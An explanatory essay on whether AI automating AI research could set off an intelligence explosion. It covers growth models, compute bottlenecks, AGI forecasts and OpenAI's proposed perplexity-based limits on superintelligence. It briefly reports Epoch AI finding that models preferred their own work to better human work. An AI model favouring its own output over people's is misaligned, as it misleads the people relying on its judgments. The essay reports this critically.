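A feedback loop doesn't have to wait for human-level AI in everything, because AI that is good at AI research would be enough. Economists have a simple model of how strong the loop must be. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let R be the amount of research effort. The percentage growth rate of S is then

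growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. λ is usually lower because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies can hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^λ × S^(−β), or S^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises with S only if λ exceeds β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, growth slows.

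The table shows two cases in which the first doubling of S takes a year and λ is 0.75. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of S | β = 0.5 (accelerating) | β = 1 (fading) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth | 6.0 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| All ten together | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

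In both cases the software ends up about a thousand times as good. In the first case, the doubling times add up to less than 6.3 years no matter how many doublings there are, so growth is hyperbolic and the formula must stop holding before 6.3 years have passed. In the second case, there is no explosion even though AI does all the research on itself.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated the ratio λ/β in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). The ratio is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The ratios for the two cases in the table, 1.5 and 0.75, are both well inside that range.

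Davidson and Houlden also assumed that the ratio falls as software approaches its limits, which ends the explosion. They estimated a chance of about 60% that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These estimates rest partly on judgment, since past data are a poor guide to research done without any people. Such a speedup would be far from infinite but still very disruptive. Three years is roughly the time from the first version of ChatGPT to agents that could do hours of programming.

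### Chips as the bottleneck

The model leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, they have to run it, often on thousands of chips for days or weeks. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same chips, and running those researchers would take up some of them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Nordhaus used for the whole economy. Suppose that research output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is the amount of thinking and K is the number of chips. Both start at 1, and ρ (rho) is negative if research needs both. As L grows without limit and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). If ρ is −1, which is an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking makes research only twice as fast. If ρ is −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83,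 it makes research 32 times as fast. A fairly small difference in the elasticity can therefore determine whether research speeds up explosively.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used ten years of data on four AI companies to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing power. Their main calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means the substitution would be easy. When they assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current models, the elasticity was close to zero, which means extra researchers would add almost nothing without more computing power. Data from four companies aren't enough to determine whether that assumption is right.

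Davidson has replied that software kept improving at about the same rate even as the largest training runs grew so quickly that companies could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Researchers also learn a lot from small experiments, and better researchers would choose better experiments. These points make the figure of zero look too pessimistic, but they don't show that a million researchers could make good use of chips that a few thousand people already keep busy.

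### AI in AI research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

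Some of the year's results go far beyond an intern's abilities. In October OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on more than 370 open problems in mathematics. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kahn reports that people may need months or years to work through OpenAI's proofs. The singularity has arguably reached mathematics by Clark's definition, since people can't keep up with the results there.

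Success in mathematics is only partly a guide to AI research. Mathematicians can check a proof cheaply by computer, so a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems and made progress on about 9% of them. AI research also produces clear scores, but each attempt may need an expensive training run. Proving a conjecture is also evidently a different skill from coming up with one. Hassabis said at MIT in December that today's models still fail at basic questions and can't come up with original conjectures like Riemann's, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026).

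The most useful measurements are of AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks how much its researchers use AI agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs trained models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

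If a researcher's tasks are all equally long and an agent instantly finishes 46% of them, the researcher does the other 54% and the work goes 1.85 times as fast. If checking the agent's work on each task, including the ones it failed, also takes a fifth of the task's usual time, the total is 74% of the original time and the speed-up is only 1.35. But this leaves out experiments that nobody would have bothered to run without an agent. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

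A more direct measure is how fast the models improve. Developers first train a model to predict text, before training it to be an assistant. They can score its predictions by "perplexity", which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. If a model gives the correct word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

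overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the company's figures. The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. OpenAI sees a steep acceleration in 2026.

A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could a larger supply of chips. Companies spent far more on data centers over the same period, and more computing power lowers the loss even without new ideas. A better test would measure how quickly the loss falls for a fixed amount of computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does and how they divide their computing power, which would make such tests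 easier.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. The average scores were fairly high, at 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a weakness in systems that are supposed to improve themselves.

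Epoch AI studies trends in AI and doesn't build models, so its tasks may be a poor sample of the work at OpenAI. A draft that scores 82% can also save a lot of time. Still, the results fit OpenAI's description, in which people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. As long as they do, R doesn't double when S does, and the loop is weaker than in the table. Hassabis's "soft self-improvement" still seems to describe the evidence best.

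### Thorstad's five doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that few people had carefully defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. He attacks a strong version of the idea, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

His first reason for doubt is that such a claim needs strong evidence. Believers can point out that the world economy accelerated for thousands of years, though this later stopped. They can also defend a weaker claim, such as the one about three years of progress in one, which needs less evidence and would still matter a great deal.

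Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. The model includes this as β, which prevents an explosion only if it is larger than λ. In their study of research effort, Bloom and colleagues found that the ratio of λ to β is about 5 for chips but only about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. AI software could plausibly be closer to chips, but its ratio can't be inferred from another field's.

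He also expects bottlenecks, including a shortage of chips. The reply to that point depends on the same unknown elasticity. Better AI might remove a bottleneck caused by a lack of people, but it can't eliminate the time an experiment takes to run.

A fourth objection is that physics limits how small chips can get and how much energy computers can use. Physics does limit both, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so it is unlikely to be near the limit of what matter can do. Physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but not necessarily near human level.

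Finally, Thorstad argues that enormous gains in computing have often produced only steady gains in performance. In chess, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of rating points. But the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so steady growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether its growth is linear depends on the unit used. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also makes it unclear what "orders of magnitude more intelligent" would mean.

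### When AGI might arrive

Full automation of AI research probably requires something close to AGI, and forecasts of that differ by decades.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Metaculus forecasters | December 2024 | 50% chance of AGI by 2031 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI around 2030, possibly 2029 |
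| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI within two to three years |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 |

The survey of researchers is Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the Metaculus figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). Both predate the mathematical results of 2026, which would probably have led many respondents to name earlier dates. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported Hassabis's October forecast, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported Legg's. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is now in the middle of the more recent forecasts.

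The researchers' answers depended heavily on the question. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of them didn't have a firm view.

Legg and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, so they know more about unreleased models than an outsider does, but they also have more reason to be enthusiastic. Legg, at least, isn't following fashion, since in 2011 he was already naming dates around 2028. By "Minimal AGI" he means an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, which is a much lower standard than beating everyone at everything. His forecast allows only about 13 months for this, so it will soon be easy to check if people can agree on what "typically" means.

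### A limit on how far AI may go

On November 30, a week before Altman said the world was on the eve of the singularity, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a limit, and none would exceed it before showing that its safeguards were good enough for the next step, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

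Altman explained his reasons on a podcast in December. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had found the conclusion hard to accept. But Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman wasn't very confident that fully automated self-improvement would go well for people, and that he thought things people can't understand may be harder to control. Vinge would have expected such an agreement to fail, because each company gains by going a little further than its rivals.

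Any limit needs a measure, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity is a single number that is easy to compare between companies. One researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers a perplexity limit much better than a limit on computing power, since much of the recent progress came from using the same computing power more efficiently.

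Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, published his own company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it depends only on the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as programming and learns from the results, so two models with the same loss may end up with very different abilities. A company could also easily game the measure, for example by leaving some kinds of text out of the training data. Its model would then score worse on a test that includes them without losing much useful ability.

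Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit could stop the first stage of training there and put its extra chips into reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but his objection is good, and he also offered to work with OpenAI on better measures.

Perplexity also doesn't measure the distance between AI and people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that even small models from GPT-3's generation predicted text better than people did. By that measure, AI passed humanity years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. The companies would have to choose a number such as 0.7 from experience and guess what a model at that level could do.

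Altman doesn't expect the limit to be permanent, because he thinks "people will get smarter". If he means they will get better at working with AI, the companies would have to decide whether to compare a new model with a person alone or with a person using the best existing AI. If they chose the second, each model they released would raise the limit for the next one.
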